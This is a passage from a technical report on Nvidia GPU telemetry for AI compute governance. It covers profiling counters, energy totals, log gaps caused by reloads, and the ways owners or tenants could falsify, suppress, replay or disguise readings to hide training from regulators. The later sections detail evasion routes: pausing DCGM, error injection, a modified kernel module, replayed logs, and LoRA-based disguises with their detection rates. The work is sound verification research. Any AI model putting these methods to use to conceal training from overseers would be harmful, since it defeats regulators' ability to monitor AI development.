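The firmware supplies the list of profiling registers, but the host part of the driver either removes them from the ordinary map or leaves them in. At this step, Nvidia's 2019 restriction therefore depends on code that the owner can replace.

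The code overrides the administrator's setting in two cases. The restriction is always on if the host uses Nvidia's software to divide its GPUs among virtual machines. On other machines, a module compiled as a debugging build always leaves the profiling registers open.

It is less clear where the operations themselves run. The Linux kernel's list of message types for GSP firmware version 570.144 includes `GPU_EXEC_REG_OPS`, so the host can have the firmware carry out a batch of register operations. The list alone does not show that every counter reading takes this route.

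### Selecting an event

The best public example of event selection comes from Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia cards that outside developers wrote largely by studying the hardware's behavior. Nouveau supported performance counters on chips up to the Kepler generation of 2012. A 2024 patch removed that support, but the deleted code is still readable in the patch (Skeggs, 2024, *drm/nouveau/nvkm*).

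On a Fermi chip, the generation before Kepler, selecting an event involved up to three settings:

- A switch inside a unit, such as a cache, chose which of the unit's internal signals to send out. For one cache this setting was six bits long, enough for 64 choices.
- Each counter could watch up to four signals. The driver wrote four signal numbers, of eight bits each, into one 32-bit register.
- A 16-bit logic setting determined which combinations of those signals would make the counter go up.

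Each signal is either on or off in a given clock cycle, so four signals have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, and the logic setting has one bit for each. Suppose signal A is on when a unit is busy and signal B is on when it is waiting for memory. If A is the lowest bit in the numbering and B the next, two possible settings are:

1010 1010 1010 1010 (counts every cycle in which A is on)

1000 1000 1000 1000 (counts only cycles in which A and B are both on)

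With the first setting the counter records busy cycles, and with the second it records cycles in which the unit was both busy and waiting. In either case the tool later reads a whole number from the same register, and a reader can't tell from that number which setting produced it.

Nouveau's developers could make the counters run without knowing what each one counted. They gave many signals and switches placeholder names such as `unk0`, short for unknown. Nvidia's own tools need information about what the counters on current chips measure, but the open kernel module doesn't have to contain it, because it only has to deliver the register operations that a tool supplies. An examiner can therefore trace through the module's source how a value reaches a register without learning which event the value selects.

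### Keeping clocks and power steady

Chips save power by stopping the clocks of idle circuits (*clock gating*) or by cutting off their power (*power gating*). Both can distort a measurement, because a counter misses cycles while its clock is stopped, and a circuit that loses power may lose its settings. A profiling tool can therefore request that the driver hold these features in a chosen state.

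Nvidia lists six such features. Three are forms of clock gating at different levels of the chip. The others are power gating of the main engine, a slowdown of idle SMs, and a feature that appears in the header only as the abbreviation VAT.

If another tool has locked any of the requested features in the opposite state, the driver rejects the entire request and changes none of them. Requesting a feature that the chip lacks does not cause a rejection. Several tools can hold the same setting at once, and the driver counts how many still hold it. Each hold lasts until the tool releases it or ends its session.

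A tool that checks only the command's return code could easily miss a rejection. The command returns the general success code whenever the request is valid in form, even if the driver changed nothing, and the actual result is in a separate status field. The lock covers only requests from profilers, and Nvidia warns that other commands, or the RM itself, may still interfere with the settings. It repeats the warning for the newer profiler interface.

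The newer interface can also turn off dynamic MMA boost. MMA usually stands for matrix multiply-accumulate, the operation that tensor cores perform, so this setting may well affect readings of AI workloads.

The header lists an internal counterpart for the reservation command but not for the power request, so it is unclear how the driver and firmware divide the work of handling that request. The firmware probably operates the switches, since it has taken over many of the driver's management tasks.

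Turning off power saving is practical for a developer who profiles a program for a minute, but probably not for a company that runs thousands of GPUs for months. Counts of the same work may therefore differ slightly between short profiling sessions and long-term records, so a careful record would include the power settings.

### Collecting the counts

The simplest way to collect a count is to read the counter's register with another register operation. This works well for a single total at the end of a run. To follow activity over time, a tool can have the HWPM write a stream of records into memory.

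Nvidia (2023) describes how the driver prepares such a stream. The tool provides two blocks of memory, one for the records and another in which the hardware reports how many bytes the tool has not yet read. The driver then does the following:

1. It checks that the two blocks fit together within 4 gigabytes, the most address space a stream can have, and rejects the request if they do not.
2. It makes both blocks accessible to the HWPM, placing the byte count directly after the records.
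3. It makes the byte count accessible to the host's processor, so that software can tell when new records have arrived. When the GPU serves virtual machines, the driver inside the virtual machine handles this step.

As the tool reads the records, it uses another command to update its read position, which frees space for the hardware to reuse. The blocks can be in GPU memory or host memory.

The HWPM writes each record straight to memory, so the kernel module does not have to handle it. But the module controls which memory the HWPM can write to, and the tool relies on the module to set up the stream correctly.

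The command for creating a stream has an ordinary and an internal version. Nvidia's code also contains branches for when it runs on the GSP, so the company evidently compiles some of the same source into the firmware.

### The shorter route for utilization figures

Some management telemetry reaches the host without any of this preparation. The GSP firmware uses a one-second timer to send batches of utilization samples to the host part of the RM. Nvidia's code has separate figures for the main engine, the GPU's memory, and the video encoding and decoding circuits. Each figure comes with a timestamp and the ID of the process responsible.

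The host part copies the samples into its own memory one field at a time and passes them to the driver's accounting code. If the host part is still starting up when a batch arrives, it discards the batch.

The firmware chooses these measurements and when to take them, so a tool does not have to select events or reserve the HWPM. The figures can show that a process used the main engine, but not whether it used tensor cores.

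NVML can also switch a stream from a "counter collection unit" on or off and check whether it is on, using functions listed in Nvidia's *definitions related to Counter Collection Unit*.

### Turning raw counts into named metrics

Developers usually request measurements by name, and CUPTI, Nvidia's library for profiling tools, works out the register values. The measurements Nvidia lists include instruction counts, memory traffic, cache hits and misses, and program branches.

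eunomia-dev's *CUPTI Query API Tutorial* distinguishes *events*, which are raw hardware counts, from *metrics*, which CUPTI calculates from them. SM activity is a metric, because it combines counts of active and elapsed cycles.

A tool names the metrics it wants, and CUPTI, running on the host, uses them to generate a *config image*, a block of data containing the counter configuration (Nvidia's *CUPTI Profiler Host API* documents the function). For readings at regular intervals, the tool passes this image back to CUPTI along with the sampling interval, the maximum number of samples in the hardware buffer and the trigger mode (Nvidia's *CUPTI PM Sampling API* lists these settings).

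When records arrive, CUPTI decodes them into a *counter data image*, which holds the counts. The tool can check how many samples the image contains and how many are complete. Finally, CUPTI calculates the metrics from the stored counts.

A chip may not have enough counters to measure every metric a developer wants at once. Nvidia's CUPTI includes a function that reports how many *passes* a set of metrics needs. In each pass, the profiler measures a different group of events, usually while running the same GPU code again. This works for a routine that takes a few milliseconds, but it is impractical to repeat a month of training so that an inspector can collect another metric. A continuous monitor has to choose metrics that fit into one pass, or switch between groups and estimate what it missed.

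CUPTI relies on a lower-level Nvidia library called Perfworks. In version 12.6 of its CUDA software, Nvidia added functions to CUPTI that simplify the use of Perfworks and "shield users from low-level concepts". This helps programmers, but an examiner may need to understand those concepts. The CUPTI license prohibits users from modifying CUPTI, and from reverse-engineering it except where the law requires Nvidia to permit that.

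The open kernel module therefore sits between two pieces of closed software, CUPTI above it and the GSP firmware below. An examiner who wants to know whether the "SM activity" metric measures what its name suggests has to trust Nvidia or test the metric, for example by running a program that keeps a known number of SMs busy for a known time and comparing the reading with that known activity.

### Why a count needs its configuration

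Suppose a tool monitors a GPU with 132 SMs, as in the most common data-center version of Nvidia's H100. The GPU runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second, and the reading lasts one second. The tool has configured a counter in each SM to count the cycles in which at least one group of threads is active. The 132 counts add up to 118.8 billion.

In that second the SMs had 132 × 1.5 billion = 198 billion cycles between them, so

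SM activity = 118.8 billion / 198 billion = 0.6, or 60 percent.

The calculation depends on knowing what the counters counted. Nvidia's *Profiling Guide* distinguishes several things that a counter could record about *warps*, Nvidia's term for groups of 32 threads that run together. In each cycle, a scheduler inside the SM has a pool of active warps. Some are waiting, for instance for data, and the rest are eligible to run their next instruction. The scheduler issues an instruction from one eligible warp, or issues nothing if none is eligible.

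The same total would have a very different meaning under other configurations:

| What the counters counted | What 118.8 billion would mean |
|---|---|
| Cycles with at least one active warp | The SMs were active 60 percent of the time |
| Active warps, added up over every cycle | Each SM held 0.6 warps on average, about 0.9 percent of its limit of 64 |
| Instructions issued | Each SM issued 0.6 instructions per cycle, 15 percent of its limit of four |
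| Blocks of 32 bytes read from the largest cache | The SMs read 3.8 trillion bytes from the cache in one second |

An examiner could rule out some wrong labels by checking them against the chip's limits. If a log labeled the same number as 32-byte reads from main memory, the rate would be 3.8 trillion bytes per second. The H100's memory can supply at most about 3.35 trillion, so that label would be wrong. But all four interpretations in the table are physically possible, and they range from a fairly busy GPU to an almost idle one.

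A usable record must therefore include the config image or an equivalent description of the events, along with the chip model, the elapsed cycles and the number of SMs. It must also include the software version, because the same metric name could correspond to different settings in another release.

### How soon a counter runs out of digits

A counter has a fixed number of binary digits. When it passes its highest value, it wraps around to zero, much as an old car's odometer does. A 32-bit counter can hold 2³² = 4,294,967,296 different values. If it goes up in every cycle at 1.5 billion cycles per second, it wraps after

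4,294,967,296 / 1,500,000,000 ≈ 2.9 seconds.

A 64-bit counter at the same speed would take about 390 years.

The one-second example is safe even with 32-bit counters, because each SM's count averages only 900 million and software can add up the 132 counts in a larger variable. A five-second reading would be wrong if the tool ignored wrapping. With every SM active 60 percent of the time, each active-cycle counter should reach 4.5 billion and the elapsed-cycle counter 7.5 billion. Both would wrap once, leaving about 205 million and 3,205 million, so the tool would report 6.4 percent activity instead of 60.

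On the Fermi chips it supported, the Nouveau driver read each counter and the accompanying count of clock cycles as 32-bit values. Nvidia does not appear to have published the width of the counters on its current data-center GPUs. The format for register operations has room for 64-bit values, but the counters themselves could be narrower. A tool that samples many times a second is safe with either width. The width matters more to anyone who writes their own software to read the registers, or who wants to know how long they can wait between readings before a counter might wrap around and make the total ambiguous.

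### Reading counters without Nvidia's driver

No independent driver appears to offer access to the profiling counters of a current Nvidia GPU. Nouveau once did for older cards, but its lists of signals stopped at Kepler, so it did not cover the A100 or H100. Skeggs, who sent the 2024 patch removing the feature from an Nvidia email address, explained that it had "never really been used for anything", partly because Nouveau could not change clock speeds reliably enough to adjust them to the workload. Skeggs added that removing it would save the developers from reworking its interfaces.

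Linux developers are also writing Nova, a newer open-source driver for Nvidia GPUs that have a GSP. Popple's patch *gpu* added a queue to Nova for sending commands to the firmware. Nova's code already lists the message number for register operations, so its developers could probably add counter access, though they would still need to know how to select events on each chip. Nova would then replace Nvidia's kernel module but still depend on Nvidia's firmware.

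An administrator can also bypass the driver by having Linux map the GPU's registers directly into a program's memory. This approach has the same problem with event selection, and the GPU may block access to some registers. It also requires full control of the host, so an inspector could use it only with the owner's cooperation.

Intel's graphics driver is more open at this step. *i915 Perf Overview* (Bragg) describes an interface that lets a program configure a stream of GPU measurements, open it much like a file and read the records in sequence. The interface is part of the Linux kernel source, so anyone can write a tool for it without a closed library like CUPTI. However, the records still come from a kernel that the owner can modify.

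## Keeping a continuous record: resets, gaps and competing users of the counters

Most GPU counters don't keep a permanent total, and they can restart from zero without anyone choosing to clear them. To find out what a GPU did over a month, someone has to take readings throughout the month and store them elsewhere. They also need to know what restarts or interrupts each kind of reading.

### Readings that restart and readings that survive

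Profiling counters are the least durable. When a profiling session ends, the next tool can program the same registers to count something else, so a count survives only if the first tool saved it.

Power, temperature and utilization readings have no running total to lose, because each covers only the present moment or a short period before it. According to Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi, a utilization reading covers between one-sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product, and a PCIe traffic reading covers the last 20 milliseconds. A logger that reads PCIe traffic once a second therefore covers 2 percent of the time. This is probably enough to estimate average traffic over several hours, but a short burst can easily fall between two readings.

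The energy total does accumulate, but it restarts whenever the driver reloads. NVML offers it on GPUs from the Volta generation (2017) onward.

Data-center GPUs also count the memory errors they detect using error-correcting code (ECC). Nvidia's *Device Enums* distinguishes *volatile* counts, which restart each time the driver loads, from *aggregate* counts, which continue for the life of the device because the board keeps them in a small permanent store called the *infoROM*. The infoROM also holds the total time the GPU has had a driver loaded.

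| Reading | What restarts or clears it | Survives a reboot? |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling counters | A new profiling session or a driver reload | No |
| Power, temperature, utilization | Nothing, since they have no total | No |
| Total energy | A driver reload | No |
| Volatile memory-error counts | A driver reload or an administrator's command | No |
| Per-process accounting records | A driver reload, an administrator's command or newer processes | No |
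| nvidia-smi's event log | A driver reload | No |
| Aggregate memory-error counts | An administrator's command, on GPUs older than Ampere | Yes |
| Total time with a driver loaded | No listed command | Yes |

Nvidia's *Device Commands* describes a command that lets an administrator immediately reset either kind of error count to zero. According to the nvidia-smi manual, this does not work for aggregate counts on Ampere and newer GPUs, so the aggregate count on an A100 or later model should never fall. Memory errors reveal very little about how much computing a GPU did, but a permanent count can help an auditor notice when readings start coming from a different board.

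### Reloads, resets and power cycles

On Windows, the driver normally loads once each time the machine starts. On Linux it can load much more often, because by default it unloads when no program is using the GPU. An administrator can keep the driver loaded by turning on *persistence mode*. A monitoring program that stays connected to the GPU has the same effect.

Suppose persistence mode is off, and a simple logging script runs nvidia-smi at the start of each hour, saves the energy total and exits. A job runs from 10:05 to 10:55 at 500 watts, using about 0.42 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The driver then unloads because nothing else is using the GPU. When the script loads the driver again at 11:00, it probably finds an energy total close to zero, just as it did at 10:00, so the log would not show that the job had run.

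Persistence mode turns off at every reboot. If an administrator sets it by hand and forgets to do so again after a power failure, a continuous record may become one full of restarts.

A *GPU reset* clears a GPU's hardware and software state without restarting the whole machine, and administrators use it to recover from serious errors. On Windows, Nvidia implements it as a driver restart. On Linux, an administrator must first close every program that uses the GPU, including monitoring tools, so even a planned reset leaves a gap in the log. Nvidia's *Known Issues* warns that a reset on Linux may fail to apply a pending change to the ECC setting, in which case the machine needs a full reboot.

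A power cycle stops the driver and erases everything it held in memory. The infoROM keeps its contents, but the driver copies its "black box" data there only from time to time, so the stored driver time could be slightly too low after a sudden power failure.

Many driver reloads are routine. Installing a new driver requires one. According to Nvidia's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, changing who may use the profiling counters can also require one, unless the administrator uses the newer R610 permissions.

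### Per-process accounting

Nvidia's driver can also record GPU utilization and other statistics over the lifetime of each process that uses the GPU, a feature that Nvidia's *Accounting Statistics* calls *accounting mode*. The running time appears as zero until the process ends, when the driver fills in the actual figure. Nvidia reports that leaving the feature on does not reduce GPU performance.

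Accounting mode's records might be useful to an inspector, since a month-long training process would leave an entry with its running time and average GPU use. But accounting mode is off by default. The driver also keeps the records in its own memory and turns accounting mode off whenever it unloads.

Only an administrator can turn accounting on or off or clear its records. Clearing them removes the entries for processes that have ended, while turning accounting off removes all the records. On a GPU divided with Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), accounting is off and nobody can turn it on.

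Old records can also disappear without a command. The driver stores them in a circular buffer, where new records overwrite the oldest. If the buffer held 4,000 processes and the GPU ran 100 an hour, each record would last about 40 hours, so an inspector who visited once a month would see less than the last two days. Linux also reuses process numbers, and if two processes have had the same number, the driver reports only the one that ended last. A logger that copies the records every few hours would avoid most of these losses.

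### When two tools want the same counters

A continuous record of profiling counters can stop even when the driver and GPU are working normally, because a monitor that takes readings for the whole GPU cannot share the HWPM with a developer's tool.

DCGM can run into this conflict with developer tools such as Nsight Compute. An administrator resolves it by running `dcgmi profile --pause` before the developer starts and `dcgmi profile --resume` afterward. In between, DCGM stores blank values for its profiling metrics. At DCGM's usual rate of one sample per second, a 20-minute session on a server with eight GPUs would leave 9,600 blank samples for each metric, and more if the administrator forgot to resume collection.

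Power and temperature readings do not need the HWPM, so DCGM can keep collecting them during a pause. An auditor can use them to see whether the GPU was busy. An owner could also use a pause to hide a particular job, and the blank values would look the same as those from an ordinary pause.

A good log records why a value is missing. DCGM has separate status codes for no data, stale data, a metric that DCGM was not set to watch, an unreachable GPU and a GPU that needs a reset, according to pkg.go.dev, a reference site for the Go programming language. Some logging scripts replace all missing values with zero. This is a serious mistake in a record meant as evidence, because it makes an unreachable GPU look idle.

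### A 30-day example

Suppose a GPU draws an average of 500 watts for 30 days with persistence mode on. It uses

0.5 kW × 24 hours × 30 days = 360 kWh.

At the end of day 12, an administrator installs a new driver, which takes a few minutes. The energy total has reached 144 kWh and now starts again from zero. During the remaining 18 days the GPU uses

0.5 kW × 24 hours × 18 days = 216 kWh.

An auditor who takes a single reading at the end of the month sees 777.6 billion millijoules, or 216 kWh, and misses 40 percent of the energy. The reading does not look wrong, because it implies an average of 300 watts over the month, which is plausible for a data-center GPU with a lighter workload.

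An hourly log recovers almost all of the missing energy. For each pair of readings, the auditor calculates the increase as follows:

- If the new reading is at least as high as the old one, the increase is the new reading minus the old one.
- If the new reading is lower, the total restarted, so the increase is at least the new reading.

Suppose the logger takes readings at half past each hour, with an extra one at the end of the month, and the reload happens at midnight. The last reading before the reload is 143.75 kWh, and the final reading is 216 kWh. The increases add up to 359.75 kWh, which omits only the 0.25 kWh used in the half hour before midnight. With hourly readings and a steady 500 watts, a single reload can leave at most 0.5 kWh unrecorded.

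The auditor can put limits on the missing energy without assuming that the power was steady. If the GPU's power limit is 700 watts, it used at most about 0.35 kWh in the missing half hour, so the true total is between 359.75 and roughly 360.1 kWh. For 1,000 such GPUs, a single final reading would leave out 144,000 kWh, while the hourly logs would leave out at most 500 kWh.

Infrequent readings can hide a reload. If the auditor had readings only from the end of day 10 and the end of day 30, they would be 120 and 216 kWh. Because the value rose, nothing would suggest a restart, and the auditor would calculate 96 kWh for a period in which the GPU used 240 kWh. Hourly readings usually prevent this, because the first reading after a reload covers at most an hour and is almost certain to be lower than a total built up over days.

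Owners also have to keep the log until someone needs it. Prometheus, a monitoring database that many data centers use, deletes readings after 15 days by default. By the end of day 30, it would have deleted the readings from day 12, and the auditor would again have only the 216 kWh. A regulator that wants monthly totals would have to require owners to keep their logs for longer than the default.

### Signs of a gap and their innocent causes

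| Sign | Innocent causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The energy total falls | Driver update, reboot, GPU reset, replaced board | The GPU's identifier and the host's system log |
| The host's uptime is shorter than the period | Security update, power failure, maintenance | Maintenance records |
| Samples are missing or blank | Paused DCGM, crashed logger, GPU reset, a switch to MIG | Other readings from the same minutes |
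| The driver-loaded time grew by more than the log covers | Crashed logger, overwritten log file | Copies of the log stored elsewhere |
| An aggregate error count falls on an Ampere or newer GPU | Replaced board, changed GPU numbering | The GPU's identifier |
| The accounting list is empty | Accounting left off, driver reload, MIG | The accounting setting and the last reload |

Joule Profiler's *Metrics*, the documentation for an energy-measuring tool, describes the energy total as a 64-bit number of millijoules. At 500 watts, a counter of that size would take more than a million years to run out of digits and wrap around to zero, whereas a 32-bit cycle counter can do so within seconds. A fall in the energy total therefore has another cause.

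A fall in a reading could mean that the log has switched to another GPU. Nvidia warns in the nvidia-smi manual that the numbering of GPUs may change between reboots, so "GPU 3" may refer to different GPUs at different points in a log. The log should identify each GPU by its UUID, a permanent identifier that NVML provides. A new UUID in the middle of the month usually means that someone replaced a board, and the repair records should show this.

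Shortly after the driver reloads, the log may contain a burst of high utilization with no program running. Nvidia attributes this to the driver, which clears the GPU's memory as it starts if ECC is on. Such a burst next to a drop in the energy total is evidence that the driver reloaded.

Host uptime reveals only some driver reloads. A reboot always reloads the driver, but an administrator can also reload it without rebooting, as in the 30-day example. An uptime of 30 days therefore doesn't guarantee that the energy total covers all 30 days.

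Missing samples have some ordinary causes. When someone restarts nvidia-smi with the same output file, it overwrites the old file, and the log appears to begin on the day of the restart. The log's timestamps come from the host's clock and, in the standard format, include no time zone, so a change to daylight saving time can look like a missing hour. Switching on MIG makes the device's utilization figures unavailable, even though the GPU may be as busy as before.

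A mismatch between reported power and the energy total is weaker evidence of a gap. The forum thread *Value from nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption seems to be off by a factor* describes a GPU that reported about 32 watts when idle. Its energy total should have risen by 160 joules every five seconds, but it rose by only 70 to 100. An auditor who saw such a difference over a month might wrongly suspect a driver reload.

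The driver-loaded time is probably the most useful single check on a log's completeness. Suppose it grows by 719 hours over a 720-hour month, but the log covers only 600 hours. The GPU was then ready for use for at least 119 unrecorded hours. The owner may have a good explanation, such as a full disk, but can't claim the machine was switched off. In the 30-day example, the same check would find nothing wrong with a single final reading, because the reload took only minutes and the driver time kept accumulating.

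In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note that methods relying on such telemetry "read silicon the operator controls", so this check works much better against accidents than against a dishonest owner.

Gaps also matter more for some rules than others. If 1 percent of the time is missing from a log and the rest is genuine, the gaps can hide at most 1 percent of the computation the cluster could have done. That may be tolerable under a rule about very large totals. It is a bigger problem under a rule that bans all training on a cluster, because 1 percent of a month is more than seven hours on every GPU.

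## Where an owner could alter or withhold a reading

Gaps in the readings happen by accident in any data center, when a monitor is paused, a driver reloads or a log is lost. A dishonest owner could also create gaps deliberately, or hand over a complete log with false numbers. How hard this is depends on which layer of the system the owner changes. Editing a log takes only a text editor, while altering the GPU's firmware would require Nvidia's signing key or a flaw in the chip's security checks.

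### Four kinds of failure

If a GPU trained a model on Tuesday under an agreement that allows only inference, the owner's evidence about that day could mislead a regulator in four ways.

*A false value* is a number that no counter produced. For example, the log might show that the tensor cores were active in 10 percent of cycles when they were active in 50 percent.

*A true value under a false configuration* is a correct count of something other than what its label suggests. If a unit is busy 60 percent of the time and spends a quarter of that time waiting for memory, a counter set to record only the busy cycles spent waiting gives 15 percent. An owner who labels that figure "busy" hides three-quarters of the activity. An engineer could also mislabel it by accident.

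An owner could submit *a true value from another machine or time*, such as Monday's log redated to Tuesday, or the log of a neighboring GPU that really was doing inference. Replayed readings look realistic because real hardware produced them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that an operator could replay readings from permitted work while a hidden job runs.

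*No value* means that the owner stopped the monitor, lost the log or refused to provide it. The regulator can at least see that something is missing, and a rule can limit how much time can be missing.

Genuine readings can also mislead if the owner lies about the work that produced them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that learns to recognize permitted work from a recording of the operator's declared work. If the operator secretly runs training during that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without raising any alarm about the declared work. This happened even though Kimpson measured the GPU's electric current from outside, where the operator's software could not change the readings.

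### What control of each layer allows

The skill levels in this table are rough estimates, because nobody appears to have published a comparison.

| Layer | What the owner could change | Skill | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log file | Any stored value, time or GPU identifier | Very little | Conflicts with copies stored elsewhere |
| User library | The values that tools receive | Moderate | An unfamiliar file, or different results from another tool |
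| Kernel module | Permissions, counter settings and the values passed to libraries | High | A module that differs from Nvidia's release, or an extra driver reload |
| Memory buffer | Streamed profiling records, before a tool decodes them | High | Records that do not fit together |
| Virtual-machine host | What a virtual machine can see of the GPU | High | Unusual delays or hardware details |
| Firmware settings | The firmware version, and which features are on | Little | The version and settings that tools display |
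| Firmware | The reading itself, before it leaves the GPU | Very high | A failed signature check or an unexpected version |

Most of these traces are on a machine that the owner administers, so the owner may be able to remove them. An administrator who can load a modified kernel module can also edit the system log that recorded the change. Traces are more useful when they are stored elsewhere, such as in a copy of the log that the regulator receives each day.

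**Logs and monitoring services.** An owner can also falsify readings without editing the log, by using an Nvidia feature that puts invented values into DCGM. Engineers use it to check that their alarms work. In an example from Nvidia's *Error Injection*, the user enters 99,999 for a type of PCIe transmission error. DCGM then issues a health warning and recommends reconnecting the card, although nothing is wrong with it.

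The feature is off by default, but an owner can turn it on. Nvidia warns administrators to do so only on an isolated test machine, because the invented values can reach monitoring agents and other programs. The setting that controls the feature does not affect DCGM's pause function, so an owner can still withhold real values on a machine that blocks invented ones. AMD's *ECC Error Injection Testing* describes a comparable test for AMD's own monitoring software that adds fake memory errors.

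**User libraries.** Developers also use software that imitates whole GPUs, so they can test programs without buying expensive hardware. *Lab 5*, an exercise from HAMi, an open-source project for sharing GPUs among containers, uses a substitute for NVML to make a computer report eight A100s that do not exist. Nvidia's *Fake GPU Operator (Development / Testing)* explains how to simulate GPUs on a cluster that has none, and restricts the method to non-production use. These tools show that a program relying on NVML may be unable to detect whether a GPU is present, though they do not produce months of convincing readings.

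Some owners change reported readings for honest reasons. HAMi has a library that limits each container to part of a GPU's memory, and nvidia-smi then displays a virtual memory figure instead of the physical one. According to HAMi's *Troubleshooting*, programs that call NVML or the CUDA driver directly bypass this library. A change at this layer may therefore affect one tool and not another, so an examiner who compares several tools might notice it.

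A change to the kernel module can affect every tool on the machine, including one an inspector brings. Nvidia releases the open version of the module under the GPL and MIT licenses, which permit modification. The main obstacle is the module's size, since Debian's copy of the source code has about 1.15 million lines of C. Most of them have nothing to do with counters, so an experienced kernel programmer would have to find, understand and change only the relevant parts.

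An owner could restore the original module before an inspection. The driver would have to reload, which restarts the energy total, but a routine update has the same effect.

When the HWPM streams profiling records, it writes them to a memory buffer that the kernel module has prepared. If the buffer is in host memory, privileged software can normally change the records before CUPTI decodes them. This is harder than changing a finished percentage because the owner would need to understand the records' format. Substituting old records would avoid some of that work, but the owner would then need to correct the timestamps.

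An inspector might ask for administrator rights inside a virtual machine and install an unmodified driver there. This would remove the owner's module from the virtual machine but not from the host. In Nvidia's source code, the driver inside a virtual machine does not use the map of permitted registers, so the host presumably decides which registers to permit. The owner also controls the hypervisor, which determines what hardware the virtual machine can see.

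An owner can install an older driver release, with signed firmware that still has a flaw Nvidia later fixed. The owner can also turn off the GSP firmware on some GPUs, including the A100 and H100, which use it by default according to Nvidia's manual for a 2024 driver.

An owner needs the proprietary kernel module to turn the firmware off, and that module is harder to modify than the open one. Nvidia supports only the open module on Blackwell systems and on Grace Hopper, which combines a Hopper GPU with Nvidia's own CPU. Owners of these systems therefore cannot turn off the signed firmware this way, but they have the source code of the kernel module above it.

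### What signed firmware does and does not prevent

If the signature checks work, an owner cannot run altered firmware. The code inside the GPU that handles counter commands is then Nvidia's, and an owner cannot change it to halve every result.

The checks do not cover the kernel module, which passes commands to the firmware and results back to the tools. A modified module could request the wrong events, which genuine firmware would then count correctly. It could also replace the result with another number, return an old result or return nothing. The firmware's signature would remain valid in all these cases, so an inspector who confirmed that a GPU was running genuine Nvidia firmware would learn very little about the figures in the log.

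The firmware also works with kernel modules that Nvidia did not write. Nouveau can use it and requires it for RTX 40 cards, according to Phoronix's *Red Hat's Long, Rust'ed Road Ahead For Nova As Nouveau Driver Successor*. Nova will support every Nvidia GPU from the RTX 20 series onward, according to Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*. An owner can therefore run genuine firmware beneath a different driver without breaking any of Nvidia's protections.

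Attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity, firmware and settings, could expose some of these changes. But the device does not sign ordinary counter readings before they are logged.

### What a tenant can do and what an owner can do

A tenant in a container can falsify its own records, but it cannot tamper with the host, where the cloud provider takes its readings. The tenant can mislead the provider only by changing what the GPU does.

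Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise, including running training in short bursts, slowing the GPU's clock and mixing training with inference. For each test, they trained their classifier on the other disguises and tested it on the one left out. Single-GPU disguises designed without inside knowledge of the classifier escaped detection 6.2 percent of the time on average. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of training spread over several GPUs.

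Tenants who knew how the classifier worked were much better at evading it. The most successful disguise combined inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer computing resources than full training by adjusting only a small set of added weights. The classifier detected this disguise about 43 percent of the time.

Disguising the work also slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp built four disguises for training on an H200 and found that they reduced its speed by between 28.1 and 69.3 percent compared with ordinary full training. A run that would normally take 30 days would take

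30 / (1 − 0.281) ≈ 42 days with the smallest slowdown, and

30 / (1 − 0.693) ≈ 98 days with the largest.

An owner who falsifies the readings can train at full speed. Changing a stored number takes no GPU time, so the owner avoids the slowdown that makes disguising training unattractive to a tenant. A better classifier would not detect this, because the owner can give it readings from real inference.

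| | Tenant in a container | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Can edit its own log | Yes | Yes |
| Can change the host's kernel module | No | Yes |
| Can choose the firmware version | No | Yes |
| Can replay old readings to the monitor | No, if the provider takes the readings | Yes |
| Main way to hide training | Disguise the work | Falsify or withhold the readings |
| Cost in training speed | Often large | Little or none |

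Some tenants have more control because a provider may assign an entire GPU to a tenant's virtual machine. The tenant then administers the system inside that machine and can replace its kernel module. A provider that collects readings with a program inside the virtual machine has much the same problem with the tenant as a regulator has with an owner. The provider still controls the building, the power supply and the host, so it can look for evidence outside the virtual machine.

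A tenant can also split a training run among several cloud providers so that each one sees only a small part. All the readings would be correct, but no provider could tell from its own readings that the whole run had crossed a legal threshold.

The owner's control also weakens the tenant's records as independent evidence. A tenant in a container reads the GPU through the owner's kernel module, so a dishonest owner could falsify the tenant's readings. The tenant would still know which programs it ran and how long they took, and the owner would find that information much harder to change.

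### Can a privileged host forge the counters?

In the introduction to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) state, without citing a source, that counters on a GPU "can be reset, forged, or suppressed by a privileged host". They tested whether timing puzzles could reveal activity on a GPU, but did not try to tamper with a counter. The amount of evidence differs for resetting, forging and suppressing counters.

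An owner can reset the energy total and many other counts, but some counters, such as the total time with a driver loaded, have no documented reset command.

*Suppressed* is also well supported, since an administrator can pause DCGM's profiling metrics or leave accounting off with ordinary, documented commands.

*Forged* could refer to the count inside the chip or to the value a person reads. The evidence for forged reports is strong, because Nvidia's test feature makes DCGM report invented values and substitute libraries can report GPUs that do not exist. An owner could also change reports through the open kernel module. There is much less evidence that a host can make a running hardware counter hold a chosen false number while the rest of the GPU behaves normally.

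No one appears to have publicly demonstrated forged hardware counters on a data-center GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp also treat forged readings as possible, as do Rahman and Tajdari, but neither paper demonstrates them, so the agreement among the three papers is not experimental confirmation.

The lack of a published demonstration should not reassure a regulator much. If the regulator sees only what the software reports, an owner can deceive it without changing the circuit. Security researchers also have little reason to publish an attack that only involves editing open-source code on their own machine. A demonstration would still be useful because it could show how long an owner can keep false readings consistent with one another and with the GPU's real behavior.

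In their most hostile scenario, Monfared and colleagues assume that the owner may have modified the GPU's firmware as well as the host. Nvidia's firmware signing makes that difficult, but an owner could falsify a report without changing the firmware. There is therefore reason to distrust ordinary logs even if no one can defeat Nvidia's signatures.

### The hash-rate limiter

Nvidia has already tried to enforce a restriction on machines that other people owned. In February 2021 it introduced a limiter that slowed mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum on the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card, and it later extended the limiter to other models. Nvidia presented the limiter as a way to reduce demand from miners, who were buying large numbers of these cards. Miners who owned the cards had a financial reason to defeat it.

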